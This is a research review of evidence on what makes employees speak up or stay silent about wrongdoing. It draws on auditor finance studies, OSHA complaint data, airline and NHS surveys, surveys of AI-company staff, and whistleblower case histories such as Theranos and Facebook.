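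The researchers tested whether larger rewards attract worse claims by using three appeals court decisions that made suing more profitable in some parts of the United States. A 1994 decision stopped the government from blocking settlements in cases it had not joined. In 2002, another court ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint. A third decision, in a case appealed in 2007, allowed penalties much larger than the damages. Each decision applied only to courts in one region, so the researchers could compare those courts with courts elsewhere in a difference-in-differences analysis.

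Courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more suits. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer on the average investigation, and the shares of cases that it joined and that companies settled each rose by about 3%. If the additional claims had been weak, the department should have dismissed them quickly and fewer cases should have ended in settlements. The proportion of employees who had first reported the problem internally did not fall, although critics of rewards had expected it to.

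The rise in settlements is hard to explain if the extra suits had little merit. The longer investigations are weaker evidence, because they could simply mean that the claims were harder to assess. The result differs from the Hamburg experiment, where protecting anyone who reported brought many unfounded claims. The False Claims Act pays only when the government recovers money, so it works more like the rule that protected only confirmed reports. Most suits ended without a settlement both before and after the decisions.

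The law applies only when someone has defrauded the government and a court can calculate the loss. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous usually can't point to a sum that anyone could recover, and proposals to reward whistleblowers at AI companies have to address this problem.

### Personal wealth and independent judgement

Auditors regularly face a milder version of the choice to speak up when they decide whether to challenge the figures of a client who pays their fees. Some researchers have compared auditors' work with their personal finances.

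Jiang, He and Wang, in *Partner wealth and audit quality*, used property records to find the homes of 2,287 US audit partners, the senior accountants who lead audits. The average home was worth $1.34 million. Partners with more valuable homes did better audits, measured by how often their clients later had to correct material errors in their accounts. A home value one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between partners, was associated with a correction rate 0.7 percentage points lower, or 22% of the average rate.

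Better auditors may earn more and buy bigger houses. To separate skill from wealth, Jiang and colleagues split each home's value into the money the partner had invested and the gain or loss from changes in house prices. If two partners each bought a house for $700,000 and one house is now worth $1.3 million because its neighbourhood became fashionable, the difference in their wealth has little to do with their skill as auditors. The researchers found that gains of this kind also went with better audits, so wealth itself seemed to matter as well as skill.

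Their explanation is that wealthier partners have more to lose. Investors can sue a partner over a negligent audit, and the partner's own home may be at risk, so wealth gives an auditor a reason to object to false figures. At an AI company the incentive is usually the opposite, because an employee who keeps quiet about a hazard is unlikely to face a lawsuit, while one who speaks up may lose stock and have to pay lawyers. The study is good evidence that people act to protect what they own, but it doesn't show that wealth makes people braver.

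Other studies of auditors have had less clear results. Jiang and colleagues cite research on 67 Belgian audit partners that found no significant link between a partner's equity and audit quality. They also cite a British study that found no significant change in quality after audit firms adopted a legal form that shielded partners from liability for one another's mistakes.

Debt may affect judgement more directly than wealth. *Pressured Accounts* (Sun, Enemark and colleagues) used Danish tax data on the mortgages, loans, overdrafts and savings of 1,909 auditors from 2016 to 2020. Auditors with more debt relative to their assets were less likely to move to another audit firm or leave the profession. They also took on more clients and worked longer hours. A one-standard-deviation increase in the debt-to-asset ratio was associated with 8.9% more hours.

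More indebted auditors did slightly worse audits. Their clients were more likely to report results that looked managed, such as a profit just above zero. Audit quality declined for existing clients rather than new ones, so the cause did not seem to be leniency towards newly won clients. The findings held when Sun and colleagues looked at changes in regional house prices and gifts of money from parents, which affect an auditor's finances but have little to do with the auditor's skill.

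These results could mean that people in debt are afraid to upset a client they depend on, or that they are tired and overworked. The effects were smaller among auditors most at risk of unemployment, which fits the second explanation better, because they should have been largest in that group if fear of losing income were the main cause. The effects were also smaller among senior auditors.

Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which nearly half of US employees earning at least $100,000 had money worries. An AI researcher who took out a large mortgage expecting to sell stock could be a millionaire on paper and still be unable to go without pay for a few months. Company records of stock grants would not show this financial strain.

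### Which complaints regulators follow up

Even an employee who can afford to speak needs someone to act on the warning. In *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Errico, Leonelli and Raghunandan describe their study of how OSHA responded to more than 285,000 employee complaints between 2012 and 2019. OSHA does not record complainants' race, so the researchers estimated the racial make-up of each workplace from its address.

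OSHA was less likely to inspect after a complaint from a workplace with a larger share of employees from racial minorities, especially Black employees. When it did inspect workplaces with more Black employees, the inspections took longer. These differences remained after accounting for location, industry, date and type of complaint.

The inspections that followed those complaints found more severe problems and led to higher penalties. If the complaints had been less serious, the inspections should have found less, so the results suggest that OSHA required these complaints to be more serious before it would inspect. Suppose two workplaces each send in 100 complaints, ranked from 1 (least serious) to 100, and the regulator inspects the 50 most serious from the first and the 30 most serious from the second. The average rank of the inspected complaints is 75.5 at the first workplace and 85.5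 at the second. The second looks worse because the regulator did not inspect its moderately serious complaints. It might also be more dangerous overall, but that would be a reason to inspect it more often.

The disparity was larger at OSHA offices with fewer resources, where staff had to choose among more complaints. It was smaller where staff lived in racially diverse neighbourhoods or worked in politically diverse offices. The researchers estimated that the missed inspections led to injuries costing at least $27.5 million.

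Neither anonymity nor a union reduced the disparity. Unions may have kept employees willing to complain under Secure Communities, but they don't seem to make the regulator respond to complaints more equally. Employees who learn that complaints from their workplace rarely lead to an inspection have less reason to complain.

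## Surveys of flight crews, health workers and other employees

Court files and complaint records exist only because someone spoke up. With a survey, researchers can also reach people who noticed a problem but kept quiet, and ask them why. But the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and those who fear their employer may not respond at all.

### Silence by rank in airline crews

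Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew about occasions when they had a reason to speak up. Crew members said they had stayed silent on half of those occasions. By then, airlines had spent decades training crews to challenge one another.

Silence was most common among first officers, who are second in command to the captain, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, so people didn't consistently speak up more as they rose in rank. First officers and pursers may have stayed silent more often because they deal directly with the captain, while a junior flight attendant can take a concern to the purser.

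People said they stayed silent mainly because they feared damaging relationships, feared punishment, or faced operational pressures such as the need to keep a flight on time. The reasons differed between groups, so Bienefeld and Grote recommended separate measures for each instead of the same training for everyone. Savings would help only with some of these fears. For example, a first officer with years of savings may still be afraid to embarrass a captain she has to fly with for the next four days.

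Even so, these crews spoke up far more often than US retail and food service workers complained to the government in the earlier survey, though raising a concern with a colleague is usually a smaller step. If two crew members notice the same hazard and each speaks up half the time, there is a 25% chance that neither will. With four, the chance is 6%, so silence from a whole crew would be fairly good evidence that nobody has noticed a problem. This assumes they decide independently, but a captain who shouts at people may silence all four.

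The figure of one half also depends on self-reports, and people may forget minor concerns they didn't raise or prefer not to admit that they kept quiet about serious ones. A crew member who said nothing and landed safely may never have learned whether the concern was justified.

Accident records have the opposite problem, because they leave out flights on which someone kept quiet and nothing happened. In an article about the survey, HuffPost cited a US government review of 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 and blamed 84% of them on first officers' reluctance to contradict the captain. But that figure covered every accident in which a crew member failed to monitor or challenge someone else's error, including those in which the first officer never noticed the error.

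### What pilots report when it protects them

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted airlines to learn from such near misses. But it also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognised that this would discourage people from trusting a reporting system it ran, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

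The FAA therefore paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. NASA designed the system to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. It opened on April 15, 1976.

A pilot who accidentally flies 500 feet above the altitude that air traffic control assigned can send NASA a report of what happened and why. An FAA regulation, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, forbids the agency to use these reports against anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA may still learn of the error from radar and rule that the pilot broke a regulation. But NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a policy under which the FAA will waive the penalty if the pilot meets certain conditions.

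NASA (2021) lists several of these conditions. The pilot must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned of it or should have learned of it. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The violation must also have been accidental and must not reveal a lack of competence.

Unlike most whistleblowers, pilots who report their own mistakes reduce their personal risk. If a pilot sees a 10% chance that the FAA will notice an altitude error and suspend their licence for 60 days, filing a report saves six days of suspension on average, so it is worth doing even if the pilot doubts that anyone will act on it. According to AOPA, the reporting system receives about 100,000 reports a year.

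That volume shows that people in a profession with a documented problem of silence will describe errors, including their own, when doing so is safe. The share of errors they report is unknown, because nobody counts the rest. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid dataset. Pilots have the most reason to report errors that the FAA might detect anyway, so those are probably over-represented. The article adds that pilots may use the system differently as airlines adopt automatic monitoring of flight data. The number of reports could then change even if safety did not.

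The waiver is also of limited use to a whistleblower, because it protects people only from FAA penalties for their own mistakes. It doesn't bind airlines, so a pilot who reports that their airline skips maintenance has to rely on confidentiality, which is weak protection in a small team.

### Health workers who depend on a sponsor

The National Guardian's Office supports National Health Service (NHS) staff in England who raise concerns. It grew out of a 2015 report on whistleblowing by Sir Robert Francis. NHS organisations have "Freedom to Speak Up guardians", whom staff can approach if they don't want to go to their manager. Between April and November 2024, the office reviewed the experience of staff who had trained abroad. It heard from more than 850 of them and 150 guardians through surveys, interviews and focus groups.

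In its *Review of the speaking up experiences of overseas-trained workers in England* (2025), the office reported that these workers were reluctant to raise issues such as patient safety because they feared losing their right to work in the UK. The workers described this fear themselves, whereas the studies of H-1B accountants and immigration enforcement inferred a similar fear from company records and complaint numbers.

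Under visa rules, a care worker whose employer collapses can face deportation if they don't find a new sponsor within 60 days, according to Personnel Today's *Government urged to stop exploitation of migrant care staff*. The article describes a survey by the union UNISON of more than 3,000 people on health and care visas. UNISON said employers often threatened workers with deportation when they complained. Before arriving, 15% of those surveyed had paid an employer and 9% had paid a recruiter or agency. Anyone who had borrowed that money would risk losing both their visa and the income they needed to repay the loan if they complained.

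The Migrant Justice Institute surveyed 370 people in an Australian labour programme for Pacific islanders whose visas tie them to an employer. University of Technology Sydney's *Hundreds of Pacific workers in Australia would never report mistreatment* (2025) describes widespread fear of retaliation among them.

But visas were only one of the barriers in England. Overseas staff faced closer scrutiny than colleagues, and employers often penalised them before they had settled in, according to a summary by HSJ (2025), a health service journal. Some staff hesitate to speak up out of respect for authority or because of what happened to them in earlier jobs, and others worry that managers will misunderstand or dismiss them, according to the National Guardian's Office in *Why NHS leaders need cultural intelligence* (2025). Permanent residence would not remove any of these barriers. Only 16.9% of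 the guardians surveyed said their organisation trained managers to support overseas staff, and more than half didn't know whether it did.

Some people also keep quiet because they don't know where to go. The Sector's *Migrant workers are scared to speak up, new report shows* describes research for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, on violence and harassment at work. The main reason migrant workers in Australia gave for not speaking out was that they were unfamiliar with the process for getting help. Explaining the process clearly could help them, but it would do little for someone who understands it and expects to lose a visa by using it.

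The English review recruited people through an open call. McMillan (2024) reported in *Physio staff who trained overseas have a chance to air their views* that the office launched it after realising that overseas-trained staff faced more hurdles to speaking up. Workers who had faced those hurdles had the most reason to reply, while the most frightened may have avoided an official survey. The 850 replies are therefore useful for showing that the fear exists and how it works, but not for estimating how common it is.

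Workers who trained abroad also may not need a visa. Some had presumably become permanent residents or citizens, and some British citizens train overseas. A stronger test would take nurses who trained in the same country and do the same job, and compare those who still need a sponsor with those who have a permanent right to stay. If both groups were equally reluctant to raise concerns, the visa would not be the main reason.

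### Confidence in raising concerns across the NHS

The NHS in England surveys its whole workforce every autumn. In the 2025 NHS Staff Survey (2026), 766,285 of more than 1.5 million people replied, or 49%. A separate version of the NHS Staff Survey (2026) covers "bank-only" workers, who take shifts at an NHS organisation where they have no permanent or fixed-term contract. Of more than 113,000 such workers, 18,904 replied, or 17%. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement.

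| Statement | All staff, 2021 | All staff, 2024 | All staff, 2025 | Bank-only workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 71.6% | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| I am confident my organisation would address that concern | 59.5% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.1% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 61.7% |
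| I am confident my organisation would address it | 49.8% | 49.5% | 47.6% | 51.8% |

The "all staff" columns leave out bank-only workers. All four results for these staff were at a five-year low in 2025.

More staff felt secure raising a clinical concern than were confident that anyone would deal with it, so at least 15.6% felt secure but lacked that confidence. Stronger protection against retaliation would not help these people, because they doubt that a warning would achieve anything.

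In 2025, 69.8% of staff at NHS community trusts, which run services such as district nursing, felt safe to speak up about anything, compared with 54.5% at ambulance trusts. The share of doctors who felt secure raising clinical safety concerns fell from 75.1% in 2021 to 69.4% in 2023, according to the National Guardian's Office (2024). By 2023, it was slightly below the 71.5% for NHS staff as a whole. Confidence fell among both doctors in training and consultants, the most senior hospital doctors. Consultants are among the best-paid people in the NHS, so good pay evidently doesn't guarantee confidence.

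Among bank-only workers, 73.8% of registered nurses and midwives felt secure raising a clinical concern, compared with 65.3% of nursing and healthcare assistants. Assistants earn less and have less training, so they may fear retaliation more or be less sure that they can recognise unsafe practice.

Reporting can rise even as confidence falls. Among NHS staff who had experienced harassment, bullying or abuse, the share who said that they or a colleague reported it rose from 48.9% in 2021 to 54.9% in 2025. For physical violence, it rose from 71.5% to 75.4%. Both were five-year highs, and the same survey recorded five-year lows in confidence. The questions on confidence and reporting cover different problems, and much of the abuse comes from patients, who are less risky to report than a manager. Still, anyone judging how often NHS staff report problems from their stated confidence alone would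 have expected a fall.

Surveys of US hospital staff include more direct questions about behaviour. In a follow-up to a 2005 study, only 32% of respondents said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, up from 10% in the original, according to AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation*. AACN, an association of critical-care nurses, sponsored both studies with a training company.

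Non-response leaves a lot of room for error in the NHS figures. If 49% of staff replied and 71.1% of those felt secure raising a clinical concern, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the others feel secure, to 86%, if they all do. For bank-only workers, the range is 12% to 95%. The extremes are very unlikely, but staff who no longer expect to be heard may well have stopped answering surveys. Changes from year to year are more reliable, as long as the same kinds of people keep replying.

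Surveys can also give opposite overall impressions depending on whom they ask and how. In *Temporary workers, permanent voices*, the National Guardian's Office (2026) reported that 60.4% of the temporary NHS workers it surveyed said they had no voice. Their biggest barrier to speaking up was fear of losing shifts. Yet in the official survey of bank-only workers, 61.7% felt safe to speak up, slightly more than among permanent staff.

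Both results could be accurate, because someone can feel safe to speak and still think that nobody listens. The review also included people who worked through an outside staffing provider, whom the official survey excluded, and it may have attracted people with grievances. The official survey's organisers warn against comparing bank-only workers directly with permanent staff, because the questions and the kinds of people differ.

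A manager can punish a temporary worker by no longer offering them shifts, which would be hard to prove as retaliation. About 70% of the bank-only workers who replied said bank work was their main paid work. The National Guardian's Office found that 59% of temporary staff in the four lowest NHS pay bands knew how to raise a concern, compared with 71% in bands five to eight.

### Financial stress and insecure jobs

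Few surveys ask about both money and speaking up. *Who Can Afford to Voice?* (Phetmisy, 2022), a master's thesis at Rice University, covers both, using two online surveys of 268 employees and 40 supervisors. Employees under more financial stress saw speaking up as riskier. Those who saw it as riskier made fewer suggestions for improvement and kept more ideas to themselves. Phetmisy found no robust evidence that a good relationship with a supervisor weakened these links.

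In the Lloyd's Register Foundation research, employees who were struggling financially were more likely to experience harassment at work and less likely to speak up about it. The construction workers who feared deportation showed a similar pattern, with more to report but less reporting.

Both results are correlations. An anxious person may worry more about money and also see more danger in speaking up, without one causing the other. Unlike the Danish study of auditors' debts, these surveys had no outside change in people's finances that could help rule this out. Making suggestions is also different from giving a warning, and an employee too worried about money to propose a better filing system might still report a fire hazard.

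Rho, Riordan and colleagues (2023) reached a different result in *Do workers speak up when feeling job insecure?*, which used a 2020 survey representative of workers in Illinois and Michigan. They found no significant overall link between job insecurity and speaking up. But among people in nonstandard jobs, which usually include temporary and contract work, those who felt insecure spoke up less than those who felt secure.

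An overall result near zero can be the average of opposite effects in different groups. Suppose 80% of workers have standard jobs, and insecurity makes them 2.5 percentage points more likely to speak up but makes the rest 10 points less likely to do so. The average effect is then 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.

Job insecurity could plausibly make employees either more or less willing to speak up. Someone who expects to be laid off next month loses little by being fired for speaking up, like the unproductive employees in the Hamburg experiment. But someone who hopes to survive a round of layoffs has a strong reason not to annoy the manager who chooses whom to lay off.

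Financial stress has a clearer expected effect, because it makes retaliation more harmful and gives people no obvious reason to speak up more. That may be why Phetmisy found a link and Rho and colleagues did not. Timing may also have mattered, since many workers in 2020 were urgently worried about infection, which could have outweighed their fear of losing a job.

Union members in the 2020 survey spoke up more, as did people with more confidence in organised labour. But as confidence rose, insecure workers spoke up less relative to secure ones, so that confidence seems to have helped mostly people whose jobs were already safe.

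### Surveys inside AI companies

Survey evidence from AI companies is much more limited. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the site OnLabor, cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, said they were worried about their employer's approach to AI development. Gantt gives no figures. Such worry may lead employees to dissent rather than blow the whistle.

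*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes an anonymous survey by OAISIS, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers. Employees either did not know of any channel for raising concerns or feared retaliation if they used one. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought that anonymously telling a journalist might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel.

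A third employee knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would breach the company's confidentiality agreements. That belief would be wrong for some concerns, because US rules bar companies from stopping people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. But an employee who holds it will be as reluctant to report as if it were true.

These replies help explain why individuals keep quiet. Wilson and colleagues do not say how many people answered, so the replies can't show how common these views are. OAISIS also helped write the report, which urges Congress to pass a whistleblower law, and may have chosen the replies that best supported its case.

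OAISIS, now the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), has developed a new survey with Coventry University. AIWI asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops people from speaking up, which channels they know of and how companies evaluate concerns. The main part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI says it will publish a report but will not rank companies, so employees can't help or hurt their employer by exaggerating.

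Anonymity makes it harder to know who has replied, and every question is optional, including the one about where the person works. To screen out impostors, AIWI asks about details that only insiders should know, looks for contradictory answers and recruits through channels where it has some idea who people are. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee who notices this might decide not to finish it.

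The biggest uncertainty is who decides to take part. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about safety. If 30% of the worried staff and 5% of the others answer, 60 of the 100 respondents are worried, or 60%. If the worried staff are frightened and only 5% of them answer, along with 10% of the others, 10 of the 90 respondents are worried, or 11%. The true share is 20% in both cases. Without knowing the two groups' response rates, an outsider could not tell which result was closer to it.

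Randomised response is a survey method that protects people who take part. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. Suppose 400 employees use this method to answer whether they have ever kept quiet about a serious safety concern, and 260 say yes. About 200 of the 400 would have said yes because they tossed heads. The other 60 yes answers come from the roughly 200 people who told the truth, so about 30% have kept quiet.

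A manager who saw one person's "yes" could not tell whether it was true, just as random inspections stop a company from working out who complained. But the coin tosses make the estimate less precise. With 400 replies, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, twice as large as if everyone had answered directly and honestly. The method also doesn't get replies from people who are too frightened or too busy to open the survey.

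## Case histories of whistleblowers in aviation, health care and technology

Case histories can follow one person from their first doubt to the job they hold ten years later, which an anonymous survey can't do. They sometimes include details that questionnaires miss, such as who paid the lawyer. But most published case histories describe the few whistleblowers who became well known.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

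In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington non-profit that supports whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the disclosure.

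They left unknown details blank rather than guessing, so many of their results are ranges. For example, they give the share of the 30 people with a postgraduate degree as 50–67%, because the education of five was unknown.

The typical whistleblower in the sample was a well-educated man in his mid-forties at an organisation with more than 10,000 employees. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Beri and Baker describe the typical person as "doing well for themselves", but the paper gives no figures for savings, debts or family income, so the whistleblowers' prosperity is an inference from their jobs and education.

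At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Because whistleblowers have an incentive to claim good motives, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case before judging their motives. At least a third also seemed to have a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it.

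Employers retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Before they spoke up, at least 43% feared retaliation, at least 47% faced social pressure and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. Savings would have done little to reduce the social pressure or the doubt.

Four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Beri and Baker think the figure is low mainly because named people make better news stories and so are more likely to end up on a list. Anonymity was more common in Dyck and colleagues' study of corporate frauds, which didn't start from lists of famous people.

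### What lists of known cases leave out

The sample can't show that senior people are more likely to speak up, because it doesn't show how many senior and junior people knew about wrongdoing and kept quiet. Suppose 1,000 employees know of wrongdoing and 100 report it, 80 of them senior and 20 junior. The table shows what that would mean for three different mixes of senior and junior employees among the 1,000.

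| Employees who knew | Senior employees who spoke | Junior employees who spoke |
|---|---|---|
| 500 senior, 500 junior | 80 / 500 = 16% | 20 / 500 = 4% |
| 800 senior, 200 junior | 80 / 800 = 10% | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| 900 senior, 100 junior | 80 / 900 = 9% | 20 / 100 = 20% |

In every row, 80% of the whistleblowers are senior. Yet senior employees are four times as likely to speak up as junior ones in the first row, equally likely in the second and less than half as likely in the third. Executives often have the best access to information, as Beri and Baker point out, so the first row may well be the least realistic.

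The lists can also overstate the share of senior employees if their cases are more likely to become famous. Suppose 100 senior and 100 junior employees spoke up, and the lists included 20% of the senior cases and 5% of the junior ones. The lists would then contain 20 senior people and five junior ones, so the senior share would again be 80%, even though both groups spoke up equally often. Court records suggest that something like this happens. In Dey and colleagues' study of False Claims Act suits, a majority of the employees who sued were rank-and-file staff. The study's categories don't exactly match those used for the lists, since a mid-level employee may not manage anyone, but the difference in results is large.

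Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only reports that succeeded. They also looked for information on colleagues who had kept quiet, but what they found was too sparse and imprecise to publish. AIWI's collection of cases from technology companies has the same selection problem. Some change at the company followed in all six of its cases with a named whistleblower, but people whose warnings changed nothing are much less likely to appear in such a collection.

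### Shultz and Cheung at Theranos

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung allow a fairer comparison because they saw the same problem at the same company, Theranos. Elizabeth Holmes founded the Californian start-up in 2003, and it claimed that its Edison machine could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Investors valued the company at $9 billion at its peak. Shultz and Cheung joined its laboratory staff in 2013 as new graduates in their early twenties, and each resigned within about eight months.

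Cheung and Shultz had both seen Theranos's Edison machine give wrong results. Cheung tested a sample that she knew contained 0.2 units of a marker for prostate cancer, and the Edison gave readings of 8.9, 5.1 and 0.5, she said in a talk transcribed in Amara's *Theranos, whistleblowing and speaking truth to power*. When Shultz's team tested themselves for syphilis, more than 20% got a false positive, according to Smith's *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* (2025).

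Shultz's parents owned a house in Silicon Valley, and his grandfather, the former US secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the Theranos board. Cheung grew up in a one-bedroom trailer with six relatives.

Shultz could speak to Holmes directly and had eaten Thanksgiving dinner with her, as Cheung recalled in KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Erika Cheung Thinks Elizabeth Holmes Should Spend Years in Prison*. In April 2014, he sent Holmes a long email about the problems and shared it with Cheung, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). He had seen other people lose their jobs after raising concerns, but thought Holmes couldn't do that to him. Shultz resigned after Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, replied by insulting his grasp of science and telling him that anyone with a different surname would already have been punished for the email.

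Cheung took her concerns to Balwani in person, and he told her to get on with processing patients' samples. That night she called her colleague Shultz, and they went to dinner with his grandfather, George Shultz, who was on the board. Cheung reached a board member only because her colleague was related to him. George Shultz listened but believed neither of them, because accomplished people he trusted had assured him that the device would revolutionise health care. Cheung resigned the next day.

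Neither Tyler Shultz nor Erika Cheung stayed at Theranos for a year. If the company used the one-year vesting cliff common at US start-ups, they left with no stock and would have lost no money when it collapsed.

Shultz complained to New York State regulators under a false name, according to Michigan Public's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022). In an interview with the podcaster Guy Kawasaki, he instead remembered writing to a federal laboratory unit, and said the complaint seemed to have got lost. He later spoke secretly to the Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou on a prepaid phone bought with cash, but Theranos suspected him within weeks.

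Cheung also spoke to Carreyrou after he contacted her. By then she had a new job in San Francisco. According to The Australian Women's Weekly, a man waited outside her workplace all day and in the evening handed her a letter threatening legal action. It bore the address of a friend who was letting her sleep on the couch while she looked for a home, so she knew someone had been following her.

The letter prompted her to call a lawyer, who charged her nothing and suggested reporting Theranos to a regulator, which she hadn't thought of doing. She took a month to write the complaint, which led to an investigation that found serious deficiencies and stopped the company from testing patients' samples. The federal agency that oversees laboratories later banned Holmes from owning or running one for two years, according to the Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for technology employees considering speaking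 up.

Cheung, the less wealthy and less connected of the two, made the complaint that worked. Legal advice may be part of the reason. Shultz told Kawasaki that he wished he had found a lawyer while he still worked at Theranos, because a lawyer could have told him that he had a right to complain under his own name and made sure that an agency dealt with the complaint. But Cheung also complained later than Shultz, and the agencies may have handled the two complaints differently. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

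### How Theranos put pressure on them

Theranos paid private investigators $150,000 for a project named after both of them, according to Good Morning America's *Elizabeth Holmes criminal trial dominated by allegations of deception and intimidation*. It also pressured Shultz through his family. One evening his grandfather asked him at home whether he had spoken to the Wall Street Journal, while the company's lawyers waited upstairs. Shultz lied and said no, which he thinks gave him time to find his own lawyer.

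Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story* reports that Tyler Shultz's parents urged him to leave Theranos quietly. The company later wanted him to sign a statement and stop acting as a source. He refused, and the dispute that followed cost about $500,000 in legal fees. He and his parents had separate lawyers, and he told Guy Kawasaki that Theranos was trying to use up his and his parents' money. His parents said they would sell their house to pay the fees but begged him not to make them do it, and in the end they didn't have to.

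Shultz himself described the legal costs and the offer to sell the house. The claim that he could hold out because his parents owned something valuable is an inference, but a reasonable one, since few 25-year-olds could pay such a bill. The house also gave Theranos something to threaten. Cheung has described surveillance and threats but no comparable bill. A company gains less from running up legal costs for someone with no savings, but if Theranos had tried this with Cheung, she would have been in a much worse position.

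A jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to 11 years and three months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Elizabeth Holmes, et al*. At the trial, Holmes accepted that Cheung's concerns had proved correct, according to Dark Daily, a news site for laboratory managers.

Shultz and Cheung both went on to work in or near their old field. Cheung helped create a start-up accelerator in Hong Kong. She also founded a non-profit on ethics in new companies, which initially had no outside funding, and Shultz joined it. Shultz worked for about six years on a diagnostics company that closed because he couldn't raise enough money. He thought investors trusted him more than they trusted most founders, though some told him to be more like Holmes. By 2025, he had waited a decade for the SEC to decide on a reward. Their different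 backgrounds had no obvious effect on their careers, but both had the advantage of being publicly proved right.

Shultz and Cheung both spoke up, so comparing them can't explain why so many colleagues didn't. Shultz called the state of the technology "an open secret" within Theranos. Surekha Gangakhedkar, a manager who reported directly to Holmes, sent her the results of many failed tests in 2013. When Gangakhedkar resigned, she took copies of documents in case anyone blamed her. She testified in 2021, after the court granted her immunity. Because she was more senior, she had better evidence than Shultz or Cheung, but also more reason to fear prosecution.

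### Two Facebook employees and a Boeing manager

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. According to AIWI, the documents showed that the company knew its products caused harm and hid this. AIWI says her testimony directly shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, although both were already in draft when she went public.

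Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit law firm, represented Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower. She told the New York Times that she would be fine for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. Her savings and legal help are documented, but it is only an inference that she would have kept quiet without them.

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, spent much of her time there finding fake accounts and pages that politicians in several countries used to mislead their own citizens. Facebook dismissed her in 2020 and offered her $64,000 in severance if she signed a non-disparagement agreement. She refused and, on her last day, posted a long memo for her colleagues, which reached the press. She told her story publicly the following year.

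Zhang's refusal cost her $64,000, which suggests she was sincere, but it doesn't show how easily she could afford the loss. A former Facebook employee could probably live on savings for a while and find another job, so the loss may have been bearable, but $64,000 could also have been most of what she had. Unlike Haugen, who chose when to leave, Zhang lost her job before she had decided what to say in public.

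John Barnett was a quality manager at the Boeing factory in South Carolina that assembles the 787 airliner. He said managers pressed staff to overlook defects, which Boeing denied. He retired in 2017 after about three decades at the company and pursued a claim that it had retaliated against him. He is one of only four people in Beri and Baker's sample of 30 who used a legal process that could have paid them.

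The claim was still unresolved in March 2024, when Barnett died in Charleston during a week of giving evidence. The coroner ruled his death a suicide. After such a long career, he probably had a pension and some savings. He also had lawyers, but the dispute had by then lasted seven years.

### Work and money after speaking up

For *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell interviewed 58 whistleblowers in 2017 and 2018, then surveyed 92. They studied only people who had resigned, moved to another post or lost their job because they spoke up. Most lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

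Only three of the 58 said they had no difficulty paying for the consequences, and two of those were at retirement age and financially comfortable. Others described using up their savings while they looked for work, and one 53-year-old woman had moved in with her parents. Many whistleblowers evidently speak up without enough money to cover the cost, perhaps because they don't foresee it. Shultz has said he had no idea what he was getting into.

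In the survey, two-thirds of the 60 people who gave figures were earning less than before they spoke up, while 11 were earning more. Those who had been out of work took three and a half years on average to find a job. Of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting, 71% said their industry had blacklisted them. Almost a third of all respondents tried to retrain, at an average cost of about £16,000.

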